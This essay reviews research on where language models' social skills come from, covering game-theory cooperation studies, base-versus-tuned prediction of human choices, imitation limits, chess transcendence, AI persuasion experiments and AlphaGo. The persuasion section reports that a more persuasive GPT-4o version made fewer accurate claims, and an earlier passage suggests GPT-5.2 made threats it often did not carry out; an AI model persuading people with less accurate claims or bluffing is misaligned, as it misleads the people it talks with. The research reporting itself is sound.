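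GPT-5.2 punished defection for longer than people did. Without chat, it almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average. Anwar and Georgalos connect this with GPT-4, which kept defecting after its partner had returned to cooperation, but the resemblance may be superficial. Tit-for-tat best described about 90 per cent of GPT-5.2's play without chat, and that strategy resumes cooperation as soon as the partner does. About 40 per cent of the people in that condition appeared to defect all the time, so continued retaliation against them made sense.

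GPT-5.2's threats were less reliable than its cooperation. With chat before every round, players carried out their threats in only half of the 108 cases where the partner defected. Anwar and Georgalos describe this as a finding about the participants, but their counts imply that people made only about 14 threats in those conversations. GPT-5.2 must therefore have made nearly all of the 108. It may have been bluffing, or it may have decided later to forgive. Either way, a partner who noticed could have defected and often gone unpunished.

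It isn't obvious what counts as playing well with a partner like this, because GPT-5.2 left itself open to anyone willing to defect first but also helped produce a high level of cooperation that benefited both players. By contrast, Li and Shirado (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less than other models in six economic games and were less willing to enforce norms. Groups with more of these models earned less over repeated rounds. GPT-5.2 is also a reasoning model, so longer reasoning doesn't always lead to selfish play.

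## What comes from pretraining and what from later training

GPT-5.2's readiness to cooperate could come from its pretraining text, from the later training that made it an assistant, or from both, and its play can't show which. The same is true of most models in the game experiments, because researchers usually test models after both stages of training, whereas the inheritance claim is about what a model learns from text in pretraining.

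Some developers publish both a base model and the tuned model they made from it. The two models share their pretraining, so any difference between them comes from what the developer did afterwards. Base models are hard to question because they continue text and do not reliably follow instructions. Researchers therefore give both models the record of a real game up to the point just before a person's choice, and measure the probability each model assigns to every option. They then check which model's probabilities better fit what people did.

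This measures how well a model predicts people's moves, not how well it plays. A model that always expected the best move would predict badly whenever people made a worse one.

### Predicting people in repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models from 23 model families on 10,050 human decisions. In the bargaining game, people accepted or rejected proposals for dividing a sum of money that lost value each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decided 20 times whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale regardless of product quality. In the negotiation game, people haggled over a price and could leave to deal with somebody else. In these three games, people played against a language model without being told. The remaining decisions came from 195 people who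 played the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes in a study by Akata and colleagues.

For each pair and each kind of game, the winner was the twin whose probabilities correlated more closely with people's choices. Shapira and colleagues left out a pair if neither twin predicted people reasonably well or if either twin put too little probability on the permitted answers. They also tested simple games played only once and choices between two lotteries, neither of which involves any history with another player.

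| Human decisions | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal appeared within the repeated games. In the first round of bargaining, the tuned models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4.

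The comparisons are not fully independent, because many of the model pairs belong to the same family and all of them predict the same people. Counts of wins also do not measure the size of the advantage. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median difference in correlation was large in bargaining (0.36) and negotiation (0.43), but only 0.11 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes.

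When Shapira and colleagues used a prompt that asked what a human would do, the base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons with their tuned versions in bargaining and negotiation. This suggests that the tuned models don't lose simply because they answer for themselves instead of predicting someone else. The format of the prompt doesn't explain the result either, since the base models won about five times as often as they lost, whether both models in a pair got plain text or the tuned model's chat format.

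Shapira and colleagues think that tuning shifts a model from what people do towards what people approve of. In training on human preferences, developers typically reward responses that raters like and penalise the model for moving far from the base model, as measured by KL divergence. In theory, the best policy under that arrangement is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the probability that the base model gives to response x, r(x) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model would retaliate against a defector 30 per cent of the time and cooperate otherwise. If cooperating earns one more point of reward and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of cooperation by e², or about 7.4. Retaliation then falls to between 5 and 6 per cent. A model that draws on the same tendencies to predict other people will expect too little retaliation from them as well.

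This explanation also fits the cases where tuning helped. In the games played once, people's choices correlated fairly well with the Nash equilibrium (0.62), and the tuned models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than the base models'. If tuning had merely damaged the models, they should have done worse on these games too.

The base models may have succeeded partly by continuing patterns in the person's earlier choices, which the prompt includes from the second round on. Someone who has refused three offers will often refuse a fourth, and a base model can predict this without representing the person's reasons. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from modelling the opponent or from using the history in some other way. They tried a prompt without the dialogue, which might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but too few models gave usable answers.

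### A much larger set of human choices

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a much wider range of behaviour. The dataset, Psych-201, holds about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session, with their responses marked. The researchers measured the probability that models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families assigned to each response.

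Post-trained models made slightly worse predictions than their base versions in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues measure the gap with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two models' average prediction errors by the spread of those errors. The average gaps were below 0.2, which researchers conventionally call a small effect: 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for training on images.

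The gap between base and instruction-tuned models may be growing, however. Across four generations of Qwen models, base models got better at predicting people, but the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5. One possible reason for such gaps is that tuned models are overconfident, which hurts their scores because people are inconsistent. But the tuned models' top prediction also matched the person's actual choice less often, which overconfidence alone would not cause.

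Psych-201 is weaker evidence about social intelligence than its size suggests. Most of its experiments are about topics such as word meanings, gambles and learning from rewards. Only about seven of the roughly 100 studies added since an earlier version are economic games. Shapira and colleagues also used data from two of those seven, so the two papers are not fully independent.

The two studies also seem to disagree. Shapira and colleagues found that tuning helped in games played once, yet Binz and colleagues report that it hurt in every domain, including economic games, even though one of the shared datasets contains those one-shot games. Averaging over a domain can hide an exception such as these games. The prompts also differ, because a Psych-201 transcript includes everything the person chose earlier in the session, even when each game is new. If base models do well mainly by picking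 up an individual's habits, that would explain both results.

### Centaur and training on human choices

Post-training does not have to make a model less like people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101 (the predecessor of Psych-201), which contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They kept the original weights fixed and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. Only the people's responses counted towards the loss, so the model, also called Centaur, learned to predict choices and not the instructions around them. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

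Centaur's average loss on people absent from its training data was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the untuned Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to giving the person's actual choice a typical probability of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent. Centaur also beat Llama on experiments absent from its training data, including some economic games. On novel tasks in Psych-201, Centaur improved on its base model by an average of 0.28 in Cohen's d, a gain larger than the loss instruction tuning usually causes.

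One test of social understanding used an earlier study in which participants predicted the moves of either a person or an artificial player in four economic games. The artificial player's choices had the same overall statistics as a person's. Centaur predicted the human moves with 64 per cent accuracy and the artificial ones with 35 per cent. The original participants had also predicted the human moves more accurately. Centaur had apparently learned something specific to how people play, along with people's difficulty in predicting artificial players.

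Critics dispute what this success means. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms of human thought, and argues that hidden regularities in the training dataset may explain part of the success. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) discusses the limits of prediction as explanation, but credits the project with a valuable dataset and a method that means researchers don't have to build a new model for each task.

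The inheritance claim can still hold if the first criticism is right, because it does not require Centaur to think as people do. The point about regularities is a more serious problem. If people tend to repeat their last response, for example, a model can predict their responses much better by learning that habit, without learning anything about their goals. The base models in both twin studies could use the same shortcut.

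Centaur offers mixed evidence about how much models can learn from text. The untuned Llama already came close to the specialists' models, and a tiny addition to its weights was enough to overtake them, which suggests that most of the ability came from pretraining. But pretraining left a sizeable gap, and training on records of people's actual decisions closed part of it. Those records are still human data, and Centaur learned from them by imitation, with no opponent at any stage of its training.

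### Shared skill and unequal cooperation

Developers of the leading commercial models rarely release the base versions, so researchers must infer the effects of later training indirectly. One approach is to compare models from many developers, assuming they learned from broadly similar text but had different post-training. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games.

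The models scored fairly similarly in coordination, from 0.62 to 0.85, and in strategic depth, which Affonso measured with guessing games and similar tasks. They differed far more in cooperation. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5 per cent of the time. These rates pool ten games, including public goods games and others about sharing a resource or a bill, although Affonso sometimes presents them as rates for the prisoner's dilemma.

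| Model | Cooperated overall | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The overall rates are not strictly comparable, because nine of the most capable models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the other 16 also played each other. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was in the second group, cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time. Its opponents cooperated in about half of the rounds, while those of Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly three quarters. Haiku's responses suggest that it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time if its opponents had cooperated as often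 as Opus's did, so different opponents may account for a third or so of the gap between the two models. Different opponents cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it defected almost regardless of what the other player had done.

Cooperation rates also changed sharply between model generations from the same developer. The rate fell from 50.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. For Google's Flash models, the rate rose from 8.3 per cent in version 2.0 to 56.8 per cent in version 3.

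The prompts stated how many rounds there would be, so the models could plan for the end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of games in the ninth round and in none in the tenth. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most games in the tenth round, whereas people typically cooperate in the last round in 10 to 20 per cent of games. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training may have led its models to value cooperation for its own sake, but he accepts that they may just not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

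Affonso attributes the models' shared strategic skill to the mathematical and logical content of pretraining text, and their differences in cooperation to each developer's later training. The second explanation is more convincing, because it is hard to see why newer collections of human text would make one company's small models nearly stop cooperating while making another's far more cooperative. But developers do not publish enough about their pretraining data to rule it out as the cause of these differences.

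The first attribution is a guess, because Affonso didn't test any base models. Post-training could also produce similar skill if every developer trained its models on similar mathematics and reasoning problems. The models differed more than the word "converge" implies, since the highest score for strategic depth was two thirds above the lowest.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Post-training that teaches models to reason step by step might reduce cooperation. Li and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, using related pairs of models from four developers. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and can keep them or give them to the partner, who then receives double. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model chose to give.

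| Developer | Model without explicit reasoning | Model with explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95 | o1: 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100 | The same model with extended thinking: 96 |

Reasoning was associated with a collapse in cooperation in two developers' models and made little difference in the others', in DeepSeek's case because V3 hardly cooperated to begin with. Affonso found no consistent drop. In his data, DeepSeek R1 cooperated more than V3 (36.6 against 31.0 per cent), and switching on reasoning changed the cooperation rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by two percentage points or less. Most of his games ran for several rounds against the same player, which gives a careful reasoner a motive to cooperate that a single round lacks.

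However, longer interaction did not restore cooperation in Li and Shirado's own repeated game. Groups of four played a public goods game for ten rounds without knowing how long it would last. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by keeping its points while they contributed, and GPT-4o gradually gave less.

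Another of their experiments shows that a model can become less cooperative without further training. In a single round of the public goods game, GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly, but 33 per cent of the time when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. The weights were the same in both cases, so GPT-4o must already have been able to produce either answer.

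Li and Shirado suggest that preference training makes models generous by default. They trace the greed of models that reason to techniques researchers developed for programs that play poker, a zero-sum game. The link to poker is speculative. A simpler explanation is that keeping the points earns more in a single round, and a model that works through the payoffs will find this. The same argument appears in textbooks, so the calculated answer may come from human text as much as the generous one does.

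### Which social behaviour comes from text

The best evidence that models inherit social intelligence from text comes from prediction. Base models can anticipate how people bargain over several rounds, and later training tends to make them worse at it. This holds both for the Olmo models, whose training data is public, and for models whose data is undisclosed. The ability to track beliefs also seems to come from text, since instruction tuning made little difference in Trott and colleagues' tests. Neither result shows how well a base model would play if it chose its own moves.

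How much a model cooperates, by contrast, is weak evidence of what it learned from text. Human writing contains generosity, revenge and advice to defect in the last round, and a base model assigns some probability to all of them. Post-training and the length of the model's reasoning strongly affect which one appears. When an assistant loses by being too pleasant, as models often did in SocialEval, it may well have learned the tougher move from text, and later training may have made that move unlikely.

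The origin of strategic depth is the least certain. The experiment in which models beat people at rock-paper-scissors included no base models, so the winning models' skill might come from text, from reinforcement learning on problems with no opponent, or from both, with reasoning practice helping a model use what it had learned from text.

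## Whether imitation is limited to human level

A model that learns social skills from human text may be unable to become more skilled than the people who wrote it. If so, developers could use text to build a competent negotiator but would need another kind of training to build one better than the best people. Several researchers think imitation has a limit of this sort, though for different reasons. The replies draw on the mathematics of prediction, on chess and on recent experiments in which chatbots tried to change people's political views.

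### The argument from fixed data

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues imagine an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, whose results helped start quantum physics. The algorithm could not have predicted what the experiment would show.

They think a learner needs a steady supply of new data to keep improving, and that other learners are a good source. An autocurriculum provides some of this data. When the process keeps going, with each innovation building on earlier ones, they call it compounding innovation. Learners who only copied each other could not sustain it, because a behaviour has to be in the data before anyone can copy it.

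Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues don't think competition is enough either. In two-player zero-sum games, improving players end up in cycles like those Leibo and colleagues described. No multi-agent algorithm had achieved compounding innovation when Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues wrote, and they expect it to require lasting relationships and organised groups as well as rivalry.

Their physics example shows a limit on knowledge more than a limit on skill. A physicist who had read the same books could not have predicted the result either, but could run the experiment and learn from it. Similarly, a model trained only on text from before the telephone would know nothing about telephone fraud, but nobody alive at the time knew about it either. These examples are a good reason to expect that text alone will not keep a model up to date with new ways of dealing with people, but a weaker reason to think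 that it can't use familiar ones better than the people who wrote the text.

### Learning from consequences

In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), Richard Sutton objected to imitation itself, however much data there is. He argued that a language model learns what a person did in a given situation, with the implied advice to do the same. It has no goal, so it has no standard for judging whether the person acted well. For a reinforcement learner, the right action is the one that earns reward, and it can check what people have taught it against that standard. Sutton also denied that language models have a model of the world, because they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen.

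That last distinction is less sharp in social life, where the consequence of an action is often what someone says in reply. In the transcript of a negotiation, the seller's answer is a consequence of the buyer's offer, and pretraining scores the model on predicting both. The training data therefore includes consequences, though only of moves that people actually made. The model can also draw the wrong conclusions from them. Suppose buyers make very low offers mainly when they know the seller is desperate. Low offers will then often succeed in the transcripts, but a model that makes them to ordinary sellers will do badly. A negotiator who tried low offers on all kinds of sellers would soon find this out.

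Sutton adds that an unexpected reply does not change a language model. Patel answers that a model can notice a mistake in its own written reasoning and take another approach. Models also adapted to their opponents during games of rock-paper-scissors. But this learning lasts only while the text of the game is in the model's context, whereas a person who has been bluffed once may remember it for years.

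Patel mainly replied that imitation gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience, a point Karpathy also made the following month. Patel pointed to the model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thinks mathematics is a special case, closer to planning, and that a system has to learn about the empirical world by acting in it. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle. But he said that in practice researchers become attached to that knowledge and lose to others whose methods make better use of growing computing power, as he had argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*.

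Sutton developed his alternative with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes their claim that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge extracted from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit". Social skill isn't on that list, and it would be harder to learn from experience than mathematics or coding, because a computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether someone handled a business partner well.

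Silver gave another reason in a talk that Physics World reported. He said that supplying a system with what people already know does not answer the deepest question for AI, which is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself. Building a system that can do this is a reasonable research goal, but a system could match or surpass humans at negotiation without meeting it.

### Copying and inventing

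The psychologist Alison Gopnik expects imitation to have a limit because she thinks copying and discovering are different abilities. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe language models as cultural technologies, which help people pass on what others know, much as writing and libraries do. They call models "efficient imitation engines" that researchers can use to find out how far imitation goes, and they think it is a mistake to ask whether a model is an intelligent agent.

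Yiu and colleagues compared children, adults and models on a task about tools. In one version, participants had to say which object went best with a familiar tool such as a drawing compass, and the models did almost as well as people. In the other, participants had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler (which people associate with compasses), a teapot with a round base, and a stove. Across such problems, children aged three to seven picked the object that would work about 85 per cent of the time, and adults did so about 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4 scored about 76 per cent, and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model only a few months older, scored about 9 per cent.

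The children's success is impressive, since they have read almost nothing. But GPT-4 was much closer to the children than to the older model, so the result is poor evidence of a permanent limit. The task may also need less invention than it seems. Text contains the facts that teapots have round bases and that tracing round an object copies its outline, so the participant only has to combine them.

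Yiu and colleagues also looked at whether models could discover new causal structures. This is closer to what people do when they meet a stranger, because getting to know someone means trying things and seeing how that person responds. Discovering such structures depends on being able to act, which a model can't do during pretraining but can do in conversation.

### Mistakes over long tasks

An imitator could also fall below the level of the people it copies. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed why in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a learner has some chance of making a mistake on each move, even in situations like those in its training data. A mistake may put it in a situation that its teachers never got into, where it has no examples to follow and may go on making bad moves until the task ends.

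In a task of T moves, a mistake on the first move can spoil all T of them, one on the second can spoil T − 1, and so on. For small ε, the expected number of bad moves can therefore reach about

εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

The expected number of bad moves grows with the square of the task's length. If the learner makes one mistake in every 1,000 moves, and every move after a mistake is also bad, a conversation of ten moves will contain about 0.05 bad moves on average. A conversation of 100 moves will contain about 5, roughly 90 times as many.

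This is the worst case, in which the learner never recovers. Human text gives a language model many examples of people recovering from mistakes by apologising, explaining themselves or reopening talks. A cooperative partner will also often help clear up a misunderstanding, although a rival may take advantage of it.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 that still relies on imitation. The learner acts for itself, and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The learner adds these answers to its training data and tries again. This gives it examples from the situations that its own mistakes create, and under suitable conditions the number of bad moves grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The method requires interaction and an expert willing to keep answering, but no reward or opponent.

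### Predicting people can be harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that people underestimate what pretraining demands. A network has to work out what every writer in its training data will write next, whereas each of those writers only had to be one person.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list could start with the primes and multiply them. The network is given the product first, so it can predict the rest only by factoring, which is far harder. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a network to succeed with large primes. He uses the example to show that predicting a text may take more intelligence than writing it did.

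The same asymmetry exists between people. A liar knows that a statement is false, but anyone predicting the liar's next sentence has to infer this from what the liar has said so far. A seller knows the lowest price they will accept, but a predictor has to infer it from the offers. A network can therefore keep lowering its pretraining loss by getting better at inferring concealed intentions, even after it surpasses every person at this.

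Yudkowsky's argument shows that there is room to improve beyond human level, but training may not produce that improvement. As with false beliefs, the ability may reduce prediction error too little or too rarely for a network to learn it. Even a network that learned it would still write poor moves for poor negotiators, unless something turned its better predictions into better actions. Akata and colleagues, for example, improved GPT-4's play by having it predict its partner's next move before choosing its own.

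### How a model can beat its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that a model trained only to imitate chess players can play better than all of them. They trained three small networks on human games from the website Lichess, one using only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The networks learned to predict the next characters in a written list of moves. The training data included no board, rules or player ratings, and training gave no reward for winning.

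The researchers measured each network's strength by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. When the networks chose their moves with almost no randomness, the two capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. For the first, that is 500 points above its cap, and a player with that advantage would normally score over 90 per cent against the weaker player. The network capped at 1500 did not clearly exceed its cap.

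Exact imitation could not have produced this. Suppose k players are equally likely to have made any move in the data. A network that learned the data perfectly would give each move the average of the probabilities that the players give it, and its expected result would be the average of theirs:

R(network) = [R(player 1) + … + R(player k)] / k ≤ R(best player)

The improvement came from lowering the temperature, which makes the choice less random. At temperature T, the usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour whatever was already most likely.

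Take a position in which the players jointly give the best move a probability of 0.5 and each of five mistakes a probability of 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the rule squares these numbers, and the best move gets

0.5² / (0.5² + 5 × 0.1²) = 0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 0.83

If the players instead share one mistake, which they make with probability 0.6, the best move starts at 0.4 and gets

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.16 / 0.52 ≈ 0.31

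| Temperature | Best move, when players make different mistakes | Best move, when players share one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | Over 0.99 | 0.02 |

Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote among the players. It removes mistakes that few of them make, but common mistakes become more frequent.

The chess results fit this explanation. For the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning from a given position by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and a vote removes blunders that only one player would make. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the network capped at 1500 failed because the players it learned from were too alike. In positions common enough to compare, better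 players varied less in their choice of move. On this account, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, whereas a player rated 1500 falls short of one rated 2000 because of gaps in knowledge that other players rated 1500 share.

The vote can also combine specialists. For example, two players might face positions with ten possible moves, each always finding the best move in a different half of the positions and choosing at random in the rest. Each player would find the best move 55 per cent of the time. A network trained on both would give the best move a probability of 0.55 in every position and each other move 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, it would play the best move 93 per cent of the time.

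Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts. They distinguish three ways a model can surpass its sources: removing their errors (skill denoising), relying on the right expert for each task (skill selection), and combining what different experts know to do something none of them could (skill generalization). They found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model do this.

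Few people are good at all three of calming a frightened patient, questioning a hostile witness and settling a wage dispute, but people who are good at each have written about it. A model that learns from all of them and draws on the relevant ones in each situation could be more versatile than any one writer without exceeding the best of them in any single field.

Removing errors is less promising. Some social mistakes vary from person to person, such as losing one's temper or forgetting what the other side has already conceded. But most people share others, such as reluctance to ask for enough, and a vote among writers would reinforce those. The program that best described how people play rock-paper-scissors kept only a crude count of the opponent's moves. If most people play that way, the models that beat them cannot have gained their advantage by voting.

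A low temperature can even hurt a model against an opponent. If people play rock 36 per cent of the time and the other two moves 32 per cent each, a model that always makes the most common human move will play rock every time, and anyone who notices can win every round. Chess largely avoids this problem because both players see the whole board, so a good move stays good even if the opponent expects it. Bargaining and bluffing often depend on being unpredictable.

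Zhang and colleagues write that their result is evidence only that a model can remove errors, not that it can find solutions beyond a human expert. Their networks were still weak players and lost more often than they won against the easiest version of Stockfish they faced.

### Persuasion beyond the experts

Language models have beaten people chosen for their skill at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British adults discussed policy questions by text with either a person or an AI system, without being told which. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people who had only chatted about a neutral topic.

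| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | The issues seven days ahead | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters who returned for coaching | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
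| AI systems | A prompt to persuade by giving information | About 12.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the best could win £1,000. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

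The AI also did better when money was at stake. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased it by about 7 pence. Few of these effects lasted. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the donation conversations, they could not detect an effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers.

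The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did only as well as the coached debaters, and it needed slightly longer conversations to do so, averaging 6.4 exchanges to their 4.7. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

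The AI matched elite debaters when its messages were short and surpassed them by sending far more text. A model can do this with no more insight than the best people it learned from, because imitating people does not limit it to their typing speed. The setting also favoured the AI, since the human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or start typing while they waited for a reply.

### How the persuasive models learned

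The winning systems in the persuasion study had not learned only from text, which weakens the result as evidence about imitation. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted general-purpose commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave them no extra training in persuasion. However, the developers had already given all of these models extensive post-training, and they do not publish enough detail to show what it contributed. Training on human preferences may teach some persuasion, since raters probably favour answers that convince them.

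*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, separates the stages better. The researchers trained open models of different sizes to imitate the same 100,000 ordinary chatbot dialogues, with no reward for changing anyone's mind. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used in pretraining added about 1.8 points of persuasion. Imitation on a larger scale therefore did produce more persuasive models, although the dialogues came from a chatbot that had itself been through preference training.

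The researchers then tried to make two Llama models more persuasive. They trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive AI conversations from earlier in the study, which added 0.26 points, a statistically insignificant gain. They also trained a reward model, a second network, on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This method added 2.3 points.

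Copying successful conversations thus did little, while choosing replies by their expected effect helped a good deal. This supports Sutton's point that a learner benefits from knowing which actions work. But the reward model only chose among replies that the Llama model had written, so a model trained by imitation could already write more persuasive replies than it usually did, but had no way to tell which replies those were.

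Developers' own post-training can matter even more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, and the more persuasive version also made fewer accurate claims. That difference is not much smaller than the AI's 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters in the 2026 experiments. The two studies used different comparison groups, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but the AI's lead might well have been much smaller without post-training.

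None of the methods in the 2025 study trained the model against a rival. The reward model had learned from the reactions of people who were not adapting to defeat it. A model can therefore get the feedback that Sutton thinks it needs without the competition that the social intelligence hypothesis would suggest.

But the persuasion studies test only a narrow part of social intelligence. Giving the models personal information about the listener, such as age, politics and reasons for their view, increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. A persuader who succeeds by supplying many facts has little need to work out what a particular person believes. The listeners also had nothing to gain by resisting or misleading the persuader, unlike an opponent in a negotiation.

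## Human data and self-play in Go and StarCraft

In Go and the video game StarCraft II, a player faces an opponent who is trying to win, and every game has a clear result. DeepMind trained programs for both games on records of human play and through self-play, so we can compare what each method contributed. A Go program trained without human games became stronger than any earlier program or human player, but in StarCraft, self-play without human data produced a player weaker than the game's own "very easy" computer opponent.

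### How AlphaGo used human games

A typical position in Go allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict people's moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It correctly predicted the move a person had played in 57 per cent of new positions. They then had a copy of the network play against its own earlier versions and made it more likely to play the moves that led to wins. The copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original.

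Although the copy trained by self-play was the stronger player, the finished program, AlphaGo, played better with the original network, which had learned from human games. AlphaGo chose its moves by tree search, which looks ahead by trying out likely moves and replies, and it used the network to suggest which moves to try. Silver and colleagues presume that people consider a range of promising moves, while self-play had taught the copy to focus on the single best one.

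Self-play was more useful for teaching AlphaGo to judge who was winning. A network trained to do this on human games mostly memorised the results, and its error was about twice as large on new games as on those it had seen. When the researchers instead used 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the two errors became almost equal. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, in March 2016.

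### The self-play loop of AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, DeepMind dispensed with human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and knew little more than the rules. Its network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move, along with an estimate v of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats the following steps:

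1. At each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. It uses p to decide which moves to explore and v to judge the positions they lead to. The search produces new move probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does.
2. The program plays both sides of the game in this way until somebody wins. The result, z, is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
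3. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
4. The improved network guides the next searches, for both players.

For each position, the loss is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

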